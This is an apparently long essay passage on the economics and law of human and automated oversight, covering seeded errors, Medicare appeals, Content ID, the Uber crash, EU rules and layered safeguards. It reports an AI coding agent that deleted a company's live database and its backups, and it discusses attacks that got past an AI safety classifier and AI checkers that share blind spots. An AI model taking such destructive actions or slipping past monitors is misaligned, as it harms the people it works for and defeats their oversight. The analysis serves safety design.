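Seeded errors can also give the overseer a reason to check the machine's work. Paying for accurate results becomes prohibitively expensive as the machine improves, because nearly all the money rewards work the machine got right by itself. Yin and colleagues propose making the machine fail on purpose in a small share of cases, ρ (rho), and paying the overseer a bonus, b, for each of these failures they catch.

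As before, an effort of e catches a share e of errors and costs the overseer e²/2 dollars per case. The expected gain per case is now:

ρbe − e²/2

By the same reasoning as before, the overseer chooses effort e = ρb. If the employer seeds 2% of cases and pays $25 for each catch, effort is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. This effort doesn't depend on the machine's own error rate. The overseer can't tell in advance which cases are seeded, so they put the same effort into every case and also catch half of the real errors.

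The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per case, however good the machine is. The table shows this next to the earlier figures for paying for each correct output.

| Machine's error rate | Bonus cost per real error caught | Cost per real error caught when paying for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About $5 | $95 |
| 1% | About $50 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | About $500 | $999,500 |

This is a large improvement, but catching each real error still costs more as errors become rarer. The scheme makes the overseer check, but whether checking is worthwhile still depends on how much harm each error would do. At an error rate of 0.1%, the wholesaler shouldn't spend $500 to stop a wrong reminder that costs $20.

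A cancel-only system needs one change to the scheme. Yin and colleagues meant it for people who label data, who earn the bonus only by giving the right answer. A clerk who can only cancel could collect every bonus by cancelling everything, earning an average of 50 cents per case with no effort. Deducting 50 cents from the clerk's base pay for each false cancellation would remove almost all of that gain, but the wholesaler would have to review at least some cancellations to find the false ones.

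The employer can also offer a few large bonuses instead of many small ones. In the formula, seeding 0.2% of cases with a bonus of $250 produces the same effort. If each seeded error costs $10 to prepare, this cuts the preparation cost from 20 cents per case to 2 cents. But measuring the catch rate equally well then takes ten times as many cases, and a real clerk might not work hard for a bonus that comes up once in 500 cases.

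The paper's experiments apply the effort formula to existing survey and protein data, where the scheme cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 70–80%. They don't test whether people respond to the bonuses as the formula predicts. The overseer also has to know the seeding rate and the bonus, so an employer can hide which cases are seeded but not the scheme itself.

### Mistakes that look planted

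Seeded errors are useful only if people catch them about as often as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's false threat images. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Sometimes the software made a threat seem to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Other images showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Images of loose items in trays looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with only 8% for images of bags.

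Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. A rough calculation suggests that unrealistic images account for only part of the 88%. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. But a realistic picture of a bomb may be easier to find than a carefully hidden real one. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more false threats also do better in a separate certification test.

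The payment scheme also works less well when overseers can recognise seeded errors. If half of the seeded errors are obvious, the clerk collects those bonuses without effort and only the other half reward careful checking, so effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If all of them are obvious, the clerk has no reason to look for real errors, but the measured catch rate is still 100%.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the machine's past mistakes that people corrected, because an overseer can usually identify these only by checking the work. This avoids artificial-looking errors, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody caught, including the hardest to spot. The method therefore probably overstates the catch rate too.

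Even perfectly realistic seeded errors can mislead if they are distributed differently from real ones. Suppose half the stock orders are routine and half are unusual. The program gets 1% of the routine orders wrong and 9% of the unusual ones, and the clerk misses 10% of errors in routine orders and 70% in unusual ones. If the wholesaler spreads its seeded errors evenly between the two kinds of order, the clerk catches 60% of them. But nine in ten real errors are in unusual orders, so the clerk catches only 36% of all real errors.

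Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this problem for software security, where one AI model often checks another's code. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently seeded errors. Here that is 64%/40%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that seeded errors give the correct miss rate for the machine's own errors. Ghanem expects higher ratios when the checker and the machine share training data or come from the same model family, because both are likely to have difficulty with the same things. Someone who reads the machine's answer before forming their own view may have a similar problem. To calculate the ratio, the wholesaler needs an audit that finds real errors the clerk missed, so seeded errors can't replace audits entirely.

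### How long a result lasts

A clean audit applies only to the kind of work the auditor sampled and to the version of the program that did it. At 20 orders a day, the wholesaler places about 420 a month, so 352 audits would cover most of a month's work. If the vendor updates the program every month, the wholesaler may never finish certifying one version before the next one arrives. A vendor could pool audits from many customers, but the result might not hold for a wholesaler with unusual suppliers.

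Conditions can also change while the program stays the same, as in the earlier example where a supplier's new product codes raised the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. At the higher rate, auditing one random order a day takes 59 working days to reach a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and auditing five a day takes 12. At 25 minutes each, five audits take about two hours a day, while an unnoticed change wastes more than five hours a day compared with the best check. Whether five audits a day are worthwhile therefore depends on how often such changes happen. If they happen once every few years, one audit a day may be enough, as long as someone also checks the first orders after any change of supplier or software.

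## Who pays for the errors nobody cancels?

Finding uncancelled errors takes time and money, and a deployer has little reason to spend either if other people bear the loss. The deployment formula includes all of c, but the deployer counts only the part it has to pay, so a system can save the deployer money and still leave people worse off overall.

### A tenth of the damage

With a bored clerk who catches 14% of the errors, the wholesaler's reminder program was worth running only if an escaped error cost less than about $283, counting every loss. If the wholesaler bore only a tenth of each loss, through the occasional refund or lost account, and its customers bore the rest, the program would be worth running for the wholesaler until the total loss per escaped error reached about $2,830. Between those two figures, the wholesaler would gain from running the program, but its customers would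 lose more than it gained.

Suppose a wrong reminder costs $1,000 on average, because some customers pay twice and others lose their credit with suppliers.

| Average cost per reminder | Written by hand | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and computing, paid by the wholesaler | $10.00 | $0.67 | −$9.33 |
| Wholesaler's tenth of the damage | $1.00 | $4.30 | +$3.30 |
| Customers' nine-tenths of the damage | $9.00 | $38.70 | +$29.70 |
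| Everyone together | $20.00 | $43.67 | +$23.67 |

The wholesaler saves $6.03 per reminder, or about $60,000 on 10,000 reminders. Its customers lose about $297,000 on the same 10,000, a loss economists call an external cost.

The wholesaler will also spend too little on the check. Raising the catch rate from 14% to 90% would save all parties combined $37.62 per reminder, but the wholesaler only $3.42. If the better check cost an extra $5 per reminder, the wholesaler would turn it down, even though the total savings would be more than seven times the added cost.

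A charge of $900 for each error nobody cancels would make the wholesaler bear the full cost of that error. Compensation can have the same effect, but only if the people harmed claim it. If one customer in ten claims and receives the full $1,000, the wholesaler pays an average of $100 per error, the same tenth of the loss as before. In principle a court could award each claimant ten times the loss, but it would have to know how many other people never claimed. The Australian government eventually paid for part of the harm from Robodebt, after a public inquiry and two class actions.

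### Appeals against a health insurer

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In 2024, 33 million of them had Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning that the insurer must agree to pay before treatment. If the insurer refuses, the denial stands unless the patient or the doctor appeals. The cancel option therefore belongs to the person the decision affects.

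This system has a safeguard besides the cancel option, since federal rules require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. The national figures also don't separate decisions shaped by software from other decisions. But they do show how often people use a cancel option when the stakes for them are high.

KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, published the last full count in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, wholly or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials and won at least partial approval in about 380,000 cases. The other 3.6 million denials stood without an appeal.

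For 2025, insurers had to post prior authorization percentages on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover 69% of members. The reversal rate is lower than the 2024 figure, but it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

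The most worrying numbers concern skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, reported them in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined 19 insurers in June 2024. NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests for this care.

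| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Standard requests to the six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Admissions to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Admissions to skilled nursing handled by naviHealth, June 2024 | 14% | Not given | 97% |
| Traditional Medicare, a few services only, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

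Denial rates can mislead when some insurers require more requests per member than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Humana each issued about 13 denials per 100 members, although UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Humana 5.8%. The rates differ because UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Humana received 2.2.

In the wholesaler's case, the deployer bore a small part of the loss from an error nobody cancelled. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a nursing stay can save money. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* cites an average payment of $16,000 per stay under traditional Medicare in 2023. If a private insurer pays about the same, denying 1,000 stays and reversing 171 of the denials on appeal would save it about $13 million on the other 829, less whatever it spends on cheaper care instead.

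Many of those denials may be right, and prior authorisation is meant to avoid unnecessary care. But the insurer saves as much on a wrong denial as on a right one, so catching more of the wrong ones costs it money. Members can change plans and regulators can step in, but both depend on someone noticing the wrong denials.

Some patients are also much less able to appeal than others. The Inspector General found that insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. There may be a good explanation, and the Inspector General recommends that the government look for one, but frail people in institutions are poorly placed to check an insurer's decisions.

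### 95% of what?

Out of 1,000 nursing denials, patients and doctors appealed only 180, and the insurers reversed 171 of those, or 95%. Nobody reviewed the other 820, so we don't know how many of them were wrong.

The table assumes that every reversal corrected a wrong denial and that every denial upheld on appeal was right.

| Wrong denials among the 820 without an appeal | Error rate among all 1,000 | Catch rate |
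|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% |
| One in four | 38% | 45% |
| Half | 58% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 18% |

The same appeal figures fit all four rows, so we can't tell from them whether appeals catch every wrong denial or fewer than one in five. The error rate among all denials equals the reversal rate only if people who appeal have no stronger cases than people who don't.

Patients who appeal probably do have better cases than those who don't. A doctor who knows the insurer's rules is more likely to help with an appeal that should succeed. KFF adds that some original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. The insurer could then have been right both to refuse on the evidence it had and to approve the service later, though the patient still had to wait. But a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may go home without learning that an appeal was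 likely to succeed.

The reviewer's incentives also affect the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The Inspector General has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. Medicaid managed care and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans have no such automatic review, and their insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. A high reversal rate may therefore partly show that the appeals process works. The rate also varies by service. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, far less than for skilled nursing.

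Estimating the error rate requires a random audit that includes denials nobody appealed, and the same Inspector General published one in 2022. Reviewers examined 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed. Using the reversal rate to estimate the error rate would therefore have given a figure about six times too high.

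That audit covered every kind of service, and the error rate for nursing stays could easily be higher. Even a 13% error rate, applied to the 4.1 million denials of 2024, would mean more than 500,000 refusals of care that Medicare's rules covered.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known legal case about such denials concerns nH Predict, a program that naviHealth built to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the program compares each patient with about six million others in a database. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, but he separates what the lawsuit alleges from what anyone has established.

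Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, an affiliate of UnitedHealth, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to override doctors. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that the insurer didn't cover his later care, but denies almost all of the substantive allegations. The company has said it uses the program only as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

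News reports often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time and that only about 0.2% appealed. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and 18 of those appeals succeeded. Because the other denials were not appealed, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. The alleged appeal rate is also far below the 18% that the Inspector General found for nursing admissions, although those decisions were about whether to admit a patient, while nH Predict concerns how long the patient stays.

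The lawsuit may reveal more about the people who were supposed to check the program. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. That is about five hours for a 20-day projection, so if managers applied the target to individual patients, employees had almost no freedom to disagree with the program. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. An employee in that position is formally allowed to depart from the projection but has a strong motive not to. A separate complaint alleges that another insurer, Cigna, had a system that let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

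A federal court in Minnesota has been handling the nH Predict case since November 2023. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents the families had asked for in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

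The court hasn't yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), their motion is due on 31 December 2026 and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. No court has yet ruled on how often the program is wrong.

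One of the families' proposed damages calculations could make UnitedHealth pay for errors that nobody appealed. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and received something worth less. If the court accepts this, UnitedHealth would owe money to members in general, including those who never appealed and those who never had a claim denied. The company has tried to use the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator.

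### Copyright claims on YouTube

The people affected also hold the cancel option in Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material, but they usually have much less to gain from using it. The system compares each uploaded video with recordings that copyright owners have supplied, and can automatically make a claim if it finds a match. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim either removes the video or leaves it up while the owner collects its advertising money or viewing figures. The uploader can dispute the claim.

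*YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026), the news site TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's latest transparency report, notes that claims rose by 14% in a year. Disputes remained rare, but uploaders won more than half of them. In the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of more than a billion claims, and over 65% of disputes ended in their favour.

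These figures are an even weaker guide to accuracy than the Medicare ones, because they cover less than 1% of cases. If uploaders had disputed exactly 1% of claims and won 65% of the disputes, the share of wrong claims could be anything from 0.65% to 99.65%. The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since software is good at matching recordings and most uploaders who used a famous song know that they did. But a correct match can still produce a wrong claim, for example if the copyright has expired or the claimant never owned it.

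Google's 65% includes disputes that uploaders won only because the claimant didn't reply before the deadline. A claimant with thousands of small disputes may let many of them lapse because answering isn't worth the trouble. The rule is reasonable, since the party that made the claim should lose if it doesn't defend it. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, a denial stands unless the patient appeals.

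An appeal is worthwhile when the chance of winning times the amount at stake exceeds the value of the time and effort it takes. If a wrong Content ID claim diverts $2 of advertising money and the uploader has a 65% chance of getting it back, disputing is worthwhile only if the uploader values the effort at less than $1.30. The few minutes needed to fill in the form are worth more than that, so a sensible uploader ignores the error. A million such errors would send $2 million to the wrong people, and none of the uploaders would have a good financial reason to dispute them.

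The same calculation gives a very different result for a patient. A patient with a 95% chance of winning a stay worth $16,000 has good reason to appeal unless it costs more than $15,200. Few appeals can cost that much, yet patients don't appeal 82% of nursing denials. Either many of those patients had much weaker cases, or they didn't know their chances, or they were in no condition to act. A deployer who sees only the number of appeals can't tell which explanation is right, and may assume the patients agreed with the denials.

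People can't easily leave a bad system, so the deployer is also under less pressure to fix it. When YouTube published its first figures in 2021, the digital-rights group EFF objected to their use as proof that the company protected its creators. It pointed out that users had neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements, and couldn't leave in protest because YouTube was the only real choice. The copyright owners who make claims are fewer, larger and better organised than the uploaders who are harmed by the errors.

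### The driver in the test car

An error that nobody cancels costs people money, and someone may also take the blame for it. The overseer is a likely target because they are usually the person closest to the error.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact.

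The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a likely collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

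Uber disabled the car's Volvo-built automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In the last seconds, Vasquez was the only safeguard. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to intervene, but she could have seen the road without it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

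The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had assessed the risks of its testing inadequately, done too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent, and supervised them poorly. Cameras inside the cars recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture and also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

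In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. But nobody prosecuted the managers who removed the second crew member or the engineers who programmed the delay.

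In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern by comparing the human in an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for failures over which they had only limited control. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the errors of the operators and pilots.

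Vasquez fits this description only in part. Watching a phone while in charge of a moving car is a serious failure, and she could have prevented a death by doing her job. But Uber had good reason to expect such a failure eventually, given the evidence since the 1940s that people can't keep watching for rare events. A company has to pay a second crew member on every trip, while a distracted driver costs it money only after a crash. In this case, the criminal penalty fell on Vasquez.

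This gives a deployer an unhealthy reason to keep an overseer who catches very little. At a catch rate of 14%, the wholesaler's clerk barely improves the reminders. But if customers and courts blame the clerk for each escaped error, the wholesaler bears a smaller share of c, and that alone may make the clerk worth the wage.

### What the law requires of the human

European data protection law can give deployers an incentive to add a person to the process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law permits. Even then, the law has to protect the person, usually by letting them ask for a human to intervene.

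A deployer whose clerk approves each decision can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, because the decision isn't "solely" automated. Regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that token human review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when someone at the lender formally decides.

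Similar reliance can develop wherever staff use a score. In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a program to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. The EDPS warns that deployers shouldn't use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions, and that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave deployers unsure what they have to do. But the guidance expressly avoids interpreting the law, so an injured person can't sue a deployer for ignoring it.

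The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove material automatically, but appropriately qualified staff must be involved afterwards if someone complains. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that it is unclear whether a review after the event can correct enough errors or undo the harm. Errors that nobody complains about also never reach the qualified staff, a weakness of every appeals system.

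Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, won't apply until December 2027. Schwemer and Koivisto object that it assumes people have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. The article is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

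A company that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine raises the deployer's share of c, but it goes to the state and doesn't compensate the victim. Some victims can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who only loses money, such as a person wrongly refused a benefit, can't claim under it.

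The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the mere presence of a human "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body with legal powers. None of these recommendations to the government is law yet.

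Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that people affected by a decision need to know that AI was involved, understand why it led to that result, and have an effective way to challenge it. Many people won't use a right to challenge, as the Medicare figures show, but they can't use it if they don't know there is anything to challenge.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

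After studying 41 policies, Ben Green concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they often rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. Green argues that these policies can do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

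The catch rates in earlier experiments support the first part of his argument. If people stop 14% of dangerous commands, a rule that only requires a person at the prompt lets the other 86% run. The second part is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without an oversight rule, but the wholesaler's figures can illustrate it. Say a regulator would ban a program that gets 5% of its reminders wrong, but allows it if a clerk checks each one. If the clerk catches 14% of the errors, customers still receive 43 wrong reminders per 1,000. Under the ban, the clerk would have written the reminders by hand and got 10 per 1,000 wrong.

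Green would instead require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Under this approach, the clerk's 14% would count against the program instead of in its favour.

There are also good reasons to keep a human duty. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, 2023), which Crick cites, points out that besides correcting errors, people in these systems may have to explain a decision, answer for it, slow the process down or deal with the person affected. A clerk who catches few mistakes may still be the only person a customer can telephone. The catch rate doesn't measure any of this, so a low rate doesn't prove that the clerk is useless.

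Removing the duty also doesn't guarantee that anything better will replace it. An insurer that no longer needed a doctor to review its denials might keep the savings instead of spending them on a more accurate program. People can also oversee well in the right conditions, like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had the caller's account and the original records. Abolishing human review because it often fails would also end it where it works.

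Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only that a person be present, and much weaker against a duty to show what that person achieves. Such a duty could, for example, require a deployer to publish its measured catch rate and an audit of the cases nobody challenged. The cost would fall on deployers with accurate systems as well as careless ones, and small organisations might struggle to comply. The duty still seems fair where the errors mostly hurt other people, since the deployer otherwise has little reason to measure them.

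The duty should also stay with the deployer after an overseer fails. If a company can defend itself by blaming the clerk, it gains from hiring a clerk who is likely to make mistakes. In Tempe, a rule without that defence could have held Uber responsible for relying on Vasquez alone, while still holding her responsible for looking at her phone.

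## What other safeguards could the money buy?

The clerk's one-minute check costs the wholesaler 50 cents a reminder, or $5,000 for every 10,000 reminders. Some of that money could pay for safeguards that don't depend on the clerk's attention. In the deployment calculation, the check is meant to raise the catch rate, s, and it adds v, the cost of the overseer's time. Other safeguards lower the error rate, q, or the cost of an escaped error, c, and some raise s for much less than a person's wage.

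### A second program

The wholesaler could have another program check each reminder before it goes out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI models at judging whether a text meets a given criterion. One cheap kind of model picks from a fixed list of answers and writes no explanation, and a model of this kind made about 5,000 judgements for six cents in total. The ordinary language models tested cost at least 16 times as much as the cheap kind and were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

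A program avoids the lapses of a bored human reviewer, but it may miss the same errors as the wholesaler's existing checks. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 reminders are wrong and one automatic check stops 40 of them. The wholesaler is considering a second check that would also stop 80% of errors if used alone. It costs 1 cent a reminder to run and wrongly stops 1% of correct reminders, which cost $10 each to redo, so it adds about $105 per 1,000 reminders. Its value depends on how many of the ten errors missed by the first check it would stop.

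| Of the ten missed errors, the new check stops | Errors still escaping | Combined catch rate | Cost per extra error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the two checks fail independently) | 2 | 96% | $13 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | $21 |
| 1 (they fail on nearly the same cases) | 9 | 82% | $105 |

If a wrong reminder costs $50, the new check is worth buying in the first two cases but not in the third. On its own, the new check catches 80% of errors in all three cases, so the wholesaler can't tell the cases apart by testing the checks separately. It has to run both checks on the same reminders and count the errors that both miss.

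AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so shared design needn't explain all of this agreement. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying a better checker from another vendor may not prevent shared errors.

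Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated more than 85% of the errors that the cheap models made most confidently, compared with about half if their errors had been independent. Passing the cheap model's uncertain judgements to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight, so combining models this way mostly saves money.

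A person and a program can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

A check is more likely to catch different errors if it has different information. For the wholesaler, a simple program that compares each reminder with that morning's bank statement could be more useful than a sophisticated one that rereads the ledger. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic similarly gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would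 have caught. These attacks were artificial, so the result doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Undo and delay

An undo lowers c. A wrong stock order takes 600 minutes to sort out once it has gone through. Suppose the wholesaler's suppliers let it withdraw any order within 48 hours, staff notice 70% of wrong orders in that time, and withdrawing one takes ten minutes. A wrong order then takes an average of 187 minutes to deal with. At an error rate of 5%, mistakes take up about 9.4 minutes per order with no check at all, compared with a total of 14.4 minutes for the best possible check without an undo.

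The undo also raises the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, from 0.85% to 2.8%. At a 5% error rate, a check of just under three minutes is still worth adding, but it saves only one more minute per order. The wholesaler should therefore ask suppliers what they would charge for a right to withdraw before paying someone to read every order.

An undo fails if it doesn't cover the route the machine takes. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent needed only a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, and no confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the command deleted them too. Railway already let people reverse deletions made through its website for 48 hours,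 but deletions made by programs took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to programs. PocketOS was lucky that Railway could recover the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports.

Backups can share a weakness just as two checks can. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google's cloud service deleted a large investment fund's systems. Google's copies in different regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

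Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but the wholesaler can wait before sending a reminder. Many of its wrong reminders go to customers who paid the day before and whose transfers aren't yet in the books. If the program held each reminder for a day and then read the ledger again, it would drop most of these, which would lower q without anyone having to review the reminders. If customers then pay a day later, the wholesaler loses about 22 cents in interest on a $1,000 invoice at 8% a year, less than half the price of the clerk's check.

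Waiting only helps if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a transfer arriving or a customer objecting. It's unsuitable for urgent actions, such as the emergency calls that crash detection makes.

### Start with a small batch

The wholesaler could send 20 reminders, wait a few hours for complaints, and then send the other 380. If the program has misread the date column, all 20 are wrong and several customers may ring up. The wholesaler can then stop the rest, which prevents 95% of the damage. But if the usual 20 errors are scattered among the 400 reminders, the first batch contains only one on average, so the wholesaler sees nothing unusual and sends the other 19 errors with the rest.

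Staged release therefore protects against errors with a common cause. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, learned this from two worldwide outages in November and December 2025. It already released new software in stages, with measures of success and a plan for failed releases. But it didn't stage configuration changes, and in both incidents a faulty change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare then extended staged release to these changes as part of a wider effort to make the network more resilient. That effort took its engineers more than six months.

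The method fails when harm appears slowly. If customers take three days to complain, a pause of a few hours is too short to reveal the problem. The deployer also has to be willing to stop. The department behind Robodebt went ahead despite the poor response in its pilots.

### Caps

A cap limits the largest loss. In the earlier example of a dangerous system, one escaped error in 100,000 cost $50 million, which raised the average cost of an escaped error from $20 to about $520. If a cap held the largest loss to $100,000, the average would fall to $21, far below the wholesaler's $283 limit. The system would then clearly be worth running, even though it would make just as many mistakes. People would have to handle legitimate actions above the cap, but if those are one in 1,000 and cost $10 each, that adds only a cent per action.

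But the deployer has to cap the right quantity. On 2 May 2022 a trader at a Citigroup company meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators fined the company. The *Final Notice* (2024) from one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, explains that the order system had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could. The order set off 711 alerts, 65 of them for hard blocks, in a window that displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode the soft blocks and didn't have to read the alerts first.

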